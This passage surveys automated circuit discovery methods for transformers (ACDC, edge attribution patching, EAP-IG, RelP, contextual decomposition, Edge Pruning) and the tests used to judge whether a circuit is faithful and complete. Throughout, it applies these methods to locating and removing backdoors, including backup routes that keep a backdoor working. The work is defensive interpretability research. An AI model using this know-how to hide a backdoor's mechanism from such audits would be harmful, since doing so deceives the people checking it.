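ACDC's performance depended heavily on the metric. When Conmy and colleagues replaced KL divergence with each task's own metric, ACDC's AUC fell from 0.853 to 0.461 on Greater-Than and from 0.869 to 0.589 on IOI. Yet the run that found the 68 correct edges also used the Greater-Than metric, at τ = 0.01585, so a single threshold can give a circuit with no wrong edges even when the method does badly over the whole range of thresholds.

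KL divergence is lowest when the circuit's output equals the model's, so it avoids two problems that arise with a task metric such as the logit difference. The first is that the logit difference can rise above the full model's value. If ACDC maximizes it, deleting a Negative Name Mover looks like an improvement, since that head lowers the correct name's score. ACDC never found these heads at any threshold when maximizing the logit difference. The second problem arises if ACDC instead tries to match the model's logit difference, because the circuit can overshoot that target during the search. In one run of an early version, the circuit's logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0, while the hand-traced circuit's was 3.55. When the value is too high, deleting a useful head brings it closer to the target, so ACDC discards a head that it would have kept at another point in the search.

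ACDC's results on the compiled models depended heavily on the replacement values. ACDC recovered the circuits poorly, as the table shows, when Conmy and colleagues shuffled the dataset so that each input had another one as its contrast input. When they replaced activations with zero instead, it recovered both circuits perfectly at every threshold above zero. They don't find this surprising, because almost all the weights and activations in a compiled model are zero anyway, which makes zero a natural "off" value.

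In trained models, zero ablation made the results worse. With KL divergence, ACDC's AUC fell from 0.869 to 0.539 on IOI, from 0.853 to 0.701 on Greater-Than, and from 0.982 to 0.906 on the docstring task. In one docstring run, zero ablation produced a circuit with 177 edges instead of 98, and the larger circuit's output was further from the model's. Conmy and colleagues conclude that zero ablation is misleading and advise against it in general.

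For the compiled models, the researchers also randomised the position vectors in the contrast inputs. A transformer adds a position vector to each token to encode where it is, and reversing a list depends on those positions. Without the change, two lists of the same length would have identical position vectors, so patching from one to the other would leave the position information unchanged, and ACDC would delete every component that used only this information. The choice of contrast input raises a similar issue for images. If a backdoor's trigger always sits in the same corner, a contrast image with the trigger in another corner will reveal different components from an image with no trigger.

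### The number of tests and the running time

The number of edges determines how many tests ACDC may have to run. The graph of GPT-2 Small has 12 heads and one MLP in each of its 12 layers, plus an input node, which supplies the token vectors, and an output node. If the layers are numbered from l = 0 to 11, a head in layer l can read from the input node and the 13 nodes in each earlier layer, so it has 1 + 13l possible sources. Its query, key and value inputs count separately, so it has three edges from each source. The MLP runs after the heads in its own layer, so it can read from those 12 heads as well. The output node can read from every other node.

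- Edges into heads: 12 × 3 × Σ(1 + 13l) = 36 × 870 = 31,320
- Edges into MLP layers: Σ(13 + 13l) = 13 × 78 = 1,014
- Edges into the output: 1 + 12 × 13 = 157
- Total: 31,320 + 1,014 + 157 = 32,491

This count matches the roughly 32,000 edges that Conmy and colleagues report. They also give an exact figure of 32,923, which is 432 more than this count. The difference is three for each of the 144 heads, so they probably also counted the links from each head's query, key and value to its output. Including those links also gives exactly the 305 edges they report for the induction model and the 1,377 for the docstring model.

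The number of edges depends on how finely the user divides the model. If each head has a single input instead of three, the total for GPT-2 Small falls to 11,611. If every token position has its own nodes, the total rises to about 590,000 for an IOI sentence, according to *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025). The same division gives about 25.7 million edges for Llama-3-8B.

Each test requires its own forward pass through the model, as *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) points out. The sum above shows that the number of passes grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes, although the paper describes the growth as exponential. A model like GPT-2 Small with 24 layers instead of 12 would have 134,245 edges, about four times as many, and each pass would take longer. The tests have to run one after another because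 whether ACDC keeps an edge depends on which edges it has already deleted.

The IOI run that found nine heads took 8 minutes on an Nvidia A100 GPU. Conmy and colleagues shortened the run by giving each head a single input. They note that a search still takes a while on realistic models because they have so many edges to test. A high threshold speeds up the search because ACDC deletes more branches early and doesn't have to test the edges inside them.

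ACDC can still be worth the compute it takes. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that, on models above 160 million parameters, ACDC's circuits kept 79 to 99% of the full model's accuracy. Circuits of the same size from EAP-IG, a much faster gradient-based method, kept only 2 to 15%.

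## How can a circuit be found without testing every edge?

ACDC runs a separate forward pass for each edge, and researchers have found two ways to avoid this. One is to estimate the effect of all edges at once, usually from gradients, and keep the edges with the largest estimates. The other is to give every edge an adjustable switch and train the switches by gradient descent, turning off as many as possible while keeping the output close to the full model's.

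### Edge attribution patching

Syed and colleagues introduced edge attribution patching (EAP) in 2023. It applies attribution patching to every edge in the graph. Neel Nanda had proposed attribution patching as a fast substitute for activation patching.

Let L be the metric, such as the logit difference, and let e and e′ be the vectors that an edge carries on the behaviour input and the contrast input. Deleting the edge, in ACDC's sense, means replacing e with e′. Finding the exact effect on L requires a run of the model. A first-order Taylor expansion avoids the run by treating L as a straight line whose slope is the gradient at e:

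L(e′) ≈ L(e) + (e′ − e) · ∂L/∂e

The last term is the estimated effect of deleting the edge. It is the change in activation times the gradient of the metric.

The residual stream makes this cheap to compute. A node's input is a sum, and each incoming edge supplies one term of it. Nudging one term has the same effect as nudging the whole sum by the same amount, so all edges into a node share one gradient. If z and z′ are the outputs of node u on the two inputs, the score of the edge from u to v is

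score(u → v) = (z′ − z) · ∂L/∂(input of v)

For example, suppose the vectors have only two numbers, u's output changes by (2, −1) between the two inputs, and the gradient at v's input is (0.3, 0.1). The score is then 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Scoring every edge in the model takes three steps:

1. Run the model forward on the contrast input and store each node's output.
2. Run it forward on the behaviour input and store each node's output again.
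3. Run one backward pass from L, which gives the gradient at every node's input.

Scoring all the edges takes two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of inputs, regardless of how many edges there are. The user averages each edge's scores over many pairs, ranks the edges by the absolute value of the average and keeps the top k.

EAP can't use the KL divergence that Conmy and colleagues recommended for ACDC. The divergence is at its minimum when the model is intact, and the slope at a minimum is zero, so every edge would score zero. EAP therefore needs a task metric such as the logit difference.

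Syed and colleagues compared EAP's rankings with the hand-traced circuits for indirect object identification (IOI), Greater-Than and docstring completion. EAP had the highest AUC on two of the three tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence had the highest on the third. But EAP's individual scores were poor estimates of the effects measured by real patching. On the docstring task, they explained only 27% of the variation in those effects and were typically about twice as large. To see why, the researchers gradually moved the activation on one badly misjudged edge from its behaviour value to its contrast value. The metric changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so a straight line drawn from the starting point overestimated the total change.

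### Flat gradients and the redundant heads

A gradient can also make an edge look less important than it is. Suppose a node's output is min(1, *a*), and *a* is 2 on the behaviour input and 0 on the contrast input. Changing *a* from 2 to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. But at *a* = 2 the output is saturated, meaning that a small change in *a* does not affect it, so the gradient and the EAP score are both 0.

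The pair of redundant heads with output min(1, a + b) is a harder case. Their sum of 2 is also above the cap, so the gradient with respect to each head is 0:

score of a = (0 − 1) × 0 = 0, and likewise for b

EAP therefore drops both heads, whereas ACDC keeps one of them. Even an exact calculation of single-edge patching would give both heads a score of 0, because deleting either one alone changes nothing, so the Taylor expansion is not the cause. To detect these heads, a score has to account for the effect of changing both together.

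Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, proposed a score that does this, called EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). Integrated gradients is an older technique for finding out which parts of an input matter. Instead of taking the gradient only at the behaviour input, it averages gradients along a straight path from the contrast input to the behaviour input. If x and x′ are the token vectors of the two inputs, the score is

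score(u → v) = (z′ − z) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂L/∂(input of v), with the gradient taken at x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)

where k runs from 1 to m. The model thus processes m blends of the two inputs. With m = 1 the only "blend" is the behaviour input itself, and the formula reduces to EAP.

For the redundant heads, suppose a and b both rise evenly from 0 to 1 along the path. At a fraction t of the way, the output is min(1, 2t), which rises until the halfway point and then stays flat. The gradient with respect to each head is therefore 1 in the first half and 0 in the second.

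average gradient = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

Each head therefore gets a score of 0.5 in absolute value, and the two scores add up to 1, the full change in the output. With five steps, the number Hanna and colleagues use, the gradients are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so each head scores 0.4. This is only roughly 0.5, but it is enough to keep both heads in the ranking.

EAP-IG also works with KL divergence, because the model's output on a blended input differs from its output on the behaviour input, so the gradient is no longer zero. It takes about five times as much computation as EAP. Hanna and colleagues varied the number of steps on three tasks and found that circuits from three or more steps were about equally faithful.

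### How much EAP-IG improved on EAP

Hanna and colleagues compared the two methods on six tasks in GPT-2 Small. They also built circuits from each edge's actual patching score, which show what EAP would achieve without approximation error. They measured faithfulness on a scale where 0 is the model's performance on the contrast input and 1 is its performance on the behaviour input.

The gap between EAP and EAP-IG was largest on subject–verb agreement, where the model has to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb. EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. EAP had given a low score to an edge the task depends on, the one from the token vectors to the first MLP layer. Its circuits with 100 and 200 edges were empty after the researchers removed nodes with no path from the input. On a task that asks for the category of an object ("diamonds, and other"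 should lead to "gems"), EAP-IG with KL divergence reached full faithfulness at 2,000 edges, while EAP got about halfway. The difference was at least 0.2 on naming a capital's country and about 0.1 on Greater-Than.

On IOI, EAP-IG did not improve on EAP. With the logit difference as the metric, circuits from both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits built from real patching scores quickly passed 0.8. Judging a method by a single task can therefore be misleading.

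EAP-IG's errors in estimating single patches were not consistently smaller than EAP's, so more accurate estimates don't explain its advantage. Its ranking of edges agreed better than EAP's with the ranking from real patching only on roughly the top 50 edges, and agreed less well over all edges. Yet on the category task, its circuits were even more faithful than those from real patching. The redundant heads may be part of the reason. EAP-IG moves every node along the path at once, so an edge's score can include its share of a joint effect that patching edges one by one would miss.

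Hanna and colleagues also tested a simpler method that averages only two gradients, one at the behaviour input and one at the contrast input. EAP-IG beat it only on subject–verb agreement. For the redundant heads, the two gradients are 0 and 1, so the average is again 0.5. EAP-IG also matched or beat EAP in GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, though with only 100 examples per task.

Saturation matters for backdoors because a successful trigger makes the model very confident in the target class. If the metric is the probability p of that class, its gradient with respect to the class's logit is p(1 − p), which is about 0.001 when p is 0.999, and every edge's score shrinks with it. The ranking of edges on one image may survive, but an average over many images will give the most weight to those on which the model is least confident. Using a difference in logits as the metric avoids saturation at the output,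 though earlier layers may still saturate.

### Measuring and correcting the error

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, asked where the error in attribution patching comes from. They scored individual heads, neurons and MLP layers rather than edges. If δ is the change in a component's activation, the next term of the Taylor expansion gives most of the error:

error ≈ ½ δᵀHδ

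H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the metric curves as the activation changes. Some earlier fixes corrected only for the patched component's own curvature. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole downstream network was 2 to 66 times as large as the component's own and almost uncorrelated with it. When they corrected a neuron's score using only the neuron's own curvature, the error exceeded 750%, which was worse than with no correction.

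An extra backward pass for each component computes the missing term without building the whole matrix H. If δ is large, the correction can overshoot, so it can be split into several smaller steps. The error measure is the average error on the five components that matter most, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | No correction | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
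| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual prompts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual prompts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

The correction works well on IOI in most of these models, but on factual prompts it leaves more than four fifths of the error. The contrast inputs for the factual prompts replaced one token with a random word, whereas those for IOI swapped a name, so the inputs may explain part of the difference.

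Even a moderate error in a component's estimated effect can keep it out of a circuit. In GPT-2, one head that detects repeated names ranked 7th by its true effect on the indirect object identification (IOI) task, but attribution patching underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. The correction moved it to 12th. With the circuit size fixed at 20 heads, attribution patching found 19 of the correct heads and the corrected scores found all 20.

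Zhang and Wang also use the size of the correction relative to the original score to flag components whose scores may be inaccurate. On Pythia-410M, a cut-off of 0.3 flagged 40% of the components. These included 89% of the components with an error above 50%, but only 36% of the flagged components had an error that large. In GPT-2, correcting only the components flagged by a stricter cut-off gave 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation.

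None of this would recover the redundant heads. The function min(1, a + b) is flat around the behaviour input, so its curvature there is 0 and the corrected scores are still 0. Those scores are correct for what the correction estimates, which is the effect of changing one head alone.

### Relevance patching

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the form of attribution patching but replace the gradient. Their substitute comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique that traces a network's output back to its inputs, layer by layer, using a separate rule for each type of layer. Most of the rules for transformers treat some part of a non-linear step as a constant, which makes the rest linear:

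- In layer normalisation, the rule fixes the number by which the layer divides its input.
- In an attention head, it fixes the attention weights, so only the copied content counts.
- In a GELU activation, which multiplies x by a factor Φ(x) between 0 and 1, it fixes the factor.
- Where two signals multiply each other, it halves the credit so that the total doesn't double.

The same idea applies to the redundant heads. Let s = a + b, so that the output min(1, s) can be written as s times a factor. At s = 2 the output is 1, so the factor is 0.5. Holding this factor fixed gives each head a coefficient of 0.5, the same result as integrated gradients but from a single backward pass.

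Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested attribution patching and RelP on 100 pairs of IOI prompts in eight models, from Pythia-70M to Qwen2-7B. They measured how well each method's results correlated with those of real activation patching, where 1 is perfect agreement. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, attribution patching scored 0.006 and RelP scored 0.956. This is their most striking case, and the gains for attention outputs were smaller. RelP holds the attention weights fixed, so it misses any effect that a component has by changing where a head attends. The S-Inhibition Heads in the IOI circuit work this way, which might partly explain the smaller gains.

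In a separate test on Pythia-70M, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues searched for circuits made of features that a sparse autoencoder had extracted from the model's activations. RelP's circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps, and RelP required no more computation than ordinary attribution patching, but the user has to choose suitable rules for each architecture. The researchers did not test RelP on edges between heads, so its results aren't directly comparable with those for EAP-IG.

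### Contextual decomposition

*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) presents CD-T, a method that uses no gradients. CD-T splits a head's output into a relevant part β, which is the head's deviation from its average output, and an irrelevant part γ, which is the average itself. It then carries both parts forward through the later layers, following fixed rules that keep β + γ equal to the real activation.

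In a linear layer, CD-T multiplies each part by the weight matrix separately, then divides the constant term between the two results in proportion to their sizes. If the relevant part is three times as large as the irrelevant part after the multiplication, it receives three quarters of the constant. In an attention layer, a product counts as relevant if both of its factors are relevant, and as irrelevant otherwise. For the softmax, which turns attention scores into weights, CD-T applies the function to the relevant part alone and assigns the rest of the true result to the irrelevant part.

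The search starts at the output and looks for the heads whose relevant part contributes most to it. It then makes those heads the new targets and looks for earlier heads that feed them. The relevance of a head to a set of internal targets is the sum, over the targets t, of

size of βₜ / size of γₜ

After each round, CD-T tries removing heads one by one and drops those the circuit doesn't need. The search ends when the circuit performs nearly as well as the full model or stops improving.

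Applying the softmax rule to min(1, a + b) shows how CD-T differs from patching a head out. If the average output of each head is 0, the relevant part of a is 1, and min(1, 1) = 1, so CD-T gives full credit to a. It does the same for b. CD-T measures what a head can produce by itself, which is closer to restoring an activation than to deleting one. This fits Hsu and colleagues' finding that CD-T was especially good at identifying the Backup Name Movers and Negative Name Movers in the IOI circuit.

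On IOI, Greater-Than and docstring completion, CD-T recovered the heads of the hand-traced circuits with an average AUC of 0.97. It took seconds, while ACDC often took hours. EAP was about as fast as CD-T but did slightly worse on IOI and Greater-Than. CD-T also needed fewer heads than EAP to match the full model's performance on all three tasks, though the hand-traced circuits were more faithful than those found by either method at the same size. CD-T's best docstring circuit still contained 31% of the model's heads.

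Hsu and colleagues' description of CD-T as free of approximation is true in that the two parts always add up correctly, but the rules for dividing them involve choices, such as how to share out the constant term. CD-T also ignores the direction of an effect, so a head that suppresses the behaviour ranks alongside one that supports it. Users have to tune settings such as the number of heads to add per round. The experiments covered only attention heads, so they don't show whether the method would find MLP layers that matter for a backdoor.

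### Learning a mask

The methods above score edges and leave the choice of circuit to a later step. Mask learning searches for the whole circuit at once. It freezes the model's weights and gives each edge from node j to node i a mask value z, where 1 keeps the edge and 0 removes it. The input to node i becomes

Σⱼ [ zⱼᵢ · yⱼ + (1 − zⱼᵢ) · y′ⱼ ]

where yⱼ is the current output of node j and y′ⱼ is its output on the contrast input. Training adjusts the mask values to minimise

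D_KL( full model ‖ circuit ) + λ · (number of edges kept)

The divergence term favours faithful circuits, and the second term penalises large ones. The weight λ sets the balance between them. Because all the masks are in place during training, the method accounts for how one edge's effect depends on which others are on. Scoring each edge separately can't capture this dependence.

Gradient descent works by making small changes, so it can't work directly on values that are only ever 0 or 1. Letting z take any value in between solves this, but the final circuit must either keep or remove each head, and applying a cut-off to z can change the output. With the redundant heads, z = 0.5 for both gives min(1, 0.5 + 0.5) = 1, the correct output. If the cut-off is just above 0.5, both heads are removed and the output falls to 0.

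The hard concrete distribution deals with this by making each mask value random during training, in such a way that it often lands exactly on 0 or 1. For each edge, draw a random number u between 0 and 1 and compute

s = σ( ⅔ · ln( u / (1 − u) ) + ln α )

z = min( 1, max( 0, 1.2 · s − 0.1 ) )

The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training adjusts ln α. The second line stretches this range slightly beyond 0 and 1 and then cuts off the excess, so z is exactly 0 when s is below 1/12 and exactly 1 when s is above 11/12. When ln α is −4, z is exactly 0 in about 92% of draws, and when ln α is 4, it is exactly 1 equally often. At ln α = 0, nearly all draws fall in between. The probability of keeping an edge changes smoothly with ln α, so gradient descent can adjust ln α.

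The straight-through estimator is a simpler alternative. Each edge has a number θ, and the model runs with the edge on (z = 1) if θ is positive and off (z = 0) otherwise. The true gradient of this step is zero almost everywhere, so the backward pass ignores the step and uses the gradient for z as the gradient for θ. If a smaller z would reduce the loss, θ decreases, and the edge switches off once θ drops below zero. Each edge is fully on or off throughout training, but training can be unstable because the gradient is not the true one. SafeSeek, a method for finding backdoor circuits in language models, also learns masks.

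With either technique, the size penalty leads a well-trained mask to keep only one of two redundant heads, as ACDC does. Which one it keeps may depend on chance during training.

### Edge Pruning

*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) applied hard concrete masks to edges, whereas earlier methods had masked heads or other nodes. A standard transformer adds all outputs into one residual stream, but with a mask on every edge, each node receives a different sum. Edge Pruning therefore has to store every earlier output separately, which takes more memory.

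Bhaskar and colleagues set a target for the share of edges removed, rather than fixing λ, and raise that target gradually during training. The penalty grows while the circuit misses the target. They also give each node a mask that can switch off all its outgoing edges at once, because they had trouble reaching very small circuits with edge masks alone. After training, they set each mask to on or off using a cut-off such as 0.5.

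They tested Edge Pruning in GPT-2 Small on Greater-Than, on choosing "he" or "she", and on two versions of IOI, one with a single sentence template and one with 30. Unlike most earlier studies, they measured faithfulness on examples they had not used to find the circuits. On the simpler tasks, pronouns and single-template IOI, Edge Pruning was about as faithful as ACDC and EAP for larger circuits and slightly better for small ones. It was clearly better on Greater-Than and on IOI with 30 templates. On 30-template IOI, an Edge Pruning circuit with 1.2% of the edges was as faithful as an ACDC circuit with 3.2%.

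The next table gives their results on the 30-template task when each method kept 3.4% of the edges. A lower KL divergence means a more faithful circuit. All runs used one Nvidia H100 GPU.

| Method | KL, 200 examples | Time | KL, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | not run | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

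EAP is by far the fastest method on a small dataset, but its circuit is also much less faithful than the others. Guessing between the two names would score 0.69, so both EAP and ACDC did worse than guessing at this dataset size. Syed and colleagues had found EAP about as good as ACDC, but they measured overlap with hand-traced circuits rather than faithfulness.

Edge Pruning also perfectly recovered the two circuits compiled from known programs. ACDC had done the same with zero ablation, which Bhaskar and colleagues used in this test too.

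The largest model searched was CodeLlama-13B, which has about 3.9 million edges at this level of detail. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "(not False) and False". When the prompt gave only instructions, a circuit of 1,041 edges answered 79.3% correctly, compared with 82.0% for the full model. When the prompt included worked examples, a circuit of 1,464 edges answered 87.3% correctly, compared with 89.3% for the full model. Each circuit contains less than 0.04% of the model's edges. The two circuits share 653 edges, which suggests that the model handles the two kinds of prompt in partly the same way.

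A circuit can have similar accuracy to the model and still make different mistakes. The two circuits gave the same answer as the full model on 90% and 91% of questions. The search used 32 H100 GPUs. Bhaskar and colleagues say that even such a small circuit is challenging to interpret.

### Combining a fast method with a slow one

One compromise is to discard most edges with a fast estimate and examine the rest more carefully. Syed and colleagues did this in 2023 by running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges. On the docstring task, the combination recovered the known circuit better than EAP alone. Bhaskar and colleagues suggested running a fast method before Edge Pruning, and *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) does this in GPT-2 Small, using EAP to select the highest-scoring edges and Edge Pruning to search only among them.

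This design's weakness is that the slow method can't restore anything the fast one discards. If two redundant heads both score 0 under EAP, neither reaches the second stage, and the combination does worse than the slow method alone. Averaging gradients along a path in the first stage reduces this risk, as does keeping far more edges than the final circuit needs.

Zhang and Wang mention a different combination, called Guided-AP. It patches a few components exactly to learn how attribution patching tends to err, then corrects the remaining scores accordingly.

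### The comparison in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have not settled on one method. *CircuitKIT* counts 13 discovery algorithms, and most of the studies that introduced the methods above compared them with only a few alternatives. Bhaskar and colleagues tested Edge Pruning against EAP but not EAP-IG. Hsu and colleagues left out EAP-IG too, because they expected it to perform like EAP on their tasks. Zhang and Wang excluded RelP because it scores different units.

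EAP-IG is the strongest candidate for a default method. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, it has the best average performance on *MIB* (2025), a shared benchmark for circuit discovery, though other attribution methods remain competitive. But the same study found that in models above 160 million parameters, ACDC's circuits kept far more of the model's accuracy than EAP-IG's. These results may be compatible, because the benchmark averages faithfulness over many circuit sizes, while the study compared circuits of equal size. A good benchmark average therefore doesn't guarantee good performance for a particular model and circuit size.

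Gradient scores also vary widely from one input to another. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that two of the most effective strategies in a competition based on the benchmark were combining several methods and filtering out components whose contribution was unstable. Both strategies reduce the noise in existing scores rather than introducing a new kind of score.

The fast methods sometimes fail. *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of why language models make mistakes with balanced parentheses, tried approximations such as EAP in preliminary tests but found no reasonably faithful circuits. The researchers instead patched attention heads one at a time and kept every MLP layer in the circuit to limit computation.

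A learned mask should give the smallest circuit that reproduces a backdoor. Removing the backdoor also requires finding its backup routes, which EAP-IG or CD-T is more likely to reveal. The table compares the methods, and its fourth column shows the result for the redundant heads. The results for RelP and CD-T in that column come from applying their rules to a function that neither study tested.

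| Method | Cost | What it approximates | Two redundant heads | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | one forward pass per edge tested | nothing within a test, but it never revisits a deletion | keeps one | slow; the result depends on the order of testing |
| EAP | two forward passes and one backward pass | each edge's effect as a straight line | 0 and 0 | flat gradients; can't use KL divergence; low faithfulness on harder tasks |
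| EAP with second-order correction | an extra backward pass per corrected component and step | each component's effect as a curve | 0 and 0 | one step can overshoot; large errors remain on factual prompts |
| EAP-IG | about five times EAP | an average gradient along a path of blended inputs | 0.5 each (0.4 with five steps) | weak on IOI with the logit difference; low accuracy in some larger models |
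| RelP | same as EAP | parts of non-linear steps as constants | 0.5 each | rules depend on the architecture; smaller gains for attention |
| CD-T | seconds for the three test tasks | the division of activations into two parts by fixed rules | 1 each | tested only on heads; ignores the direction of an effect; needs tuning |
| Edge Pruning | under an hour for GPT-2 Small; 32 GPUs for a 13-billion-parameter model | yes-or-no choices as adjustable probabilities | keeps one | high memory use; slower than EAP on small datasets |

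## How can one tell whether a discovered circuit is right?

A search method always returns something, even when there is nothing to find. When Conmy and colleagues shuffled the attention weights in a copy of a model, two of the older methods still partly reproduced the original model's behaviour from that copy. To check a result, researchers compare the circuit with one traced by hand, run it alone to measure its faithfulness, remove it to see whether the behaviour disappears (completeness), and look for unnecessary parts (minimality). A circuit can pass one of these tests and fail another.

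### What each test can miss

Comparing a discovered circuit with a hand-traced one takes little work, but it shows only that two searches agree. The hand-traced circuit may be incomplete, as the one for indirect object identification (IOI) was, and a new backdoor has no hand-traced circuit to compare against.

Faithfulness needs no such reference. *MIB*, the shared benchmark for circuit discovery, defines a normalised version:

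f(C) = ( m(C) − m(∅) ) / ( m(M) − m(∅) )

Here m is a metric such as the logit difference, C is the circuit, M is the full model and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. The score is 0 if the circuit does no better than the fully ablated model and 1 if it matches the full model. It can also fall outside this range. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports 3.48 for one circuit in Pythia-70M and 0.07 for one in a Gemma model. A score of 3.48 means the circuit favours the answer far more strongly than the full model does, so it is no better than a score of 1.

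A faithful circuit can still be incomplete. Suppose a classifier has a backdoor, and let m be the target class's score minus the true class's score on a triggered image. Head A adds 6 to m. Head B is a backup that adds nothing while A works but adds 5 when A is ablated.

| Components left running | m | f | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| whole model | 4 | 1 | target |
| only A | 4 | 1 | target |
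| everything except A | 3 | 0.83 | target |
| everything except A and B | −2 | 0 | true |

The circuit containing only A is perfectly faithful, yet removing it leaves the backdoor working. The faithfulness test can't reveal B because it ablates everything outside the circuit. Only the third row, which tests completeness, shows that something else can produce the behaviour.

Completeness alone is also weak evidence that a circuit is right. Removing the whole model would remove the backdoor, and so would removing any layer that the classifier needs for every image. A defender therefore has to measure accuracy on ordinary images as well.

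The simplest test of minimality deletes one node at a time from the circuit and checks whether the output changes. Applied to a circuit of A and B, it would discard B, since deleting B makes no difference while A is working. The circuit would then become incomplete. Wang and colleagues avoided this by counting a node v as necessary if it matters after the removal of some set K of other nodes:

| F(C without K and v) − F(C without K) | is large for at least one K

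With K = {A}, removing B lowers m from 3 to −2, so B stays. The drawback is that somebody has to find a suitable K for each node.

### How far the score depends on the method

Even a fixed circuit can get different faithfulness scores depending on how it is tested. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices an experimenter has to make, including whether to ablate nodes or edges, what to replace them with and at which token positions. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all six choices the same way.

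They then measured the IOI circuit again. Wang and colleagues had reported that it recovers 87% of the model's logit difference, using mean ablation of nodes at specific token positions. Changing the method moved the score from below 0% to above 100%:

- Ablating edges instead of nodes raised it substantially.
- Replacing activations with values from a contrast prompt, instead of an average, lowered it. The difference was statistically significant for nodes but not for edges.
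- Ablating at every token position, instead of only at those the circuit specifies, lowered it.

Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of edges at specific token positions, so the test that produced the 87% figure didn't quite match their claim. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges at specific positions, the median score was well over 100%.

The order of averaging matters too. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, while the circuit's are 2 and 2. Averaging over the prompts first gives 2 / 2.5, or 80%. Computing a percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%. Wang and colleagues used the first procedure on the IOI circuit, where the second also gave substantially higher scores.

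An average near 100% can also hide large errors on individual prompts. Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. A circuit that scores far above 100% on some prompts and far below it on others is a poor account of what the model does on any of them.

Miller and colleagues found similar problems with two other circuits. One was for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays. When they mean-ablated the entire model, its accuracy was about a third, as expected by chance. When they replaced its activations with those from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, accuracy fell to 0%, because the replacement supplied a wrong answer. The circuit also scored 0% in that test, though its discoverers had only wanted to locate the recall step, not everything the task needs.

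The direction of patching can make a circuit look better than it is. One test runs the model on the contrast input and restores the circuit's nodes to their values from the behaviour input, but signals from these nodes can then travel along edges outside the circuit. Running the model on the behaviour input and ablating every edge outside the circuit prevents this.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. They recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include the mechanism by which GPT-2 predicts that a name comes next. To study only how it selects between names, they recommend mean ablation, which leaves the general context in place. This explains many of the differences, but not those that come from averaging in a different order. If the contrast input for a backdoor is the same image without its trigger, ordinary image processing keeps running outside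 the circuit. Zero ablation would require the circuit to do that processing too, so the circuit would probably be larger.

### Models whose circuit is known in advance

When there is no reliable reference circuit, one can build a model around a chosen circuit, as tracr does by compiling transformers. Even then, the correct circuit depends on the ablation. In the tracr model that computes the proportion of tokens equal to x, one edge carries only position information. The edge is necessary under zero ablation, which removes that information, but not when its activations are replaced with those from contrast inputs, which have the same positions.

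Conmy and colleagues had counted that edge as part of the correct circuit while searching with contrast inputs, which is why ACDC appeared to do badly on the compiled models. Miller and colleagues made a new reference circuit containing only the edges that matter with contrast inputs. They also changed subnetwork probing and head importance scoring to work on edges. All three methods then recovered both compiled circuits perfectly. ACDC therefore didn't fail on these models, but the test can't show which method is best because all three scored perfectly.

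InterpBench (2024) is a collection of transformers that researchers trained, rather than compiled, to implement known circuits. *MIB* includes a model of this kind for the IOI task. Because the edges of its circuit are known, discovery methods can be scored by AUC, where 1 means perfect recovery. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports an AUC of 0.73 for EAP and 0.71 for EAP-IG. A version of EAP-IG that blends internal activations instead of token vectors reached 0.81. The differences are modest and come from one model and one task.

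### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* compares methods on four tasks: IOI, two-digit addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), which has an easy and a hard set. The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Each input has a fixed contrast input, and the final scores come from private test data. For IOI, the private data contains names and objects that aren't in the public data.

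The benchmark avoids choosing a single circuit size. It measures the faithfulness f of circuits Cₖ that contain a share k of the model's edges, from 0.1% up to the whole model, and summarises the results in two ways:

CPR = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk

CMD = ∫ | 1 − f(Cₖ) | dk

Both integrals run from k = 0 to 1. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that do the task well. The circuit–model distance (CMD) measures how far a circuit's behaviour is from the model's, so 0 is the best score. For a backdoor, CMD is the better guide to how the model works, whereas CPR would favour components that promote the target class.

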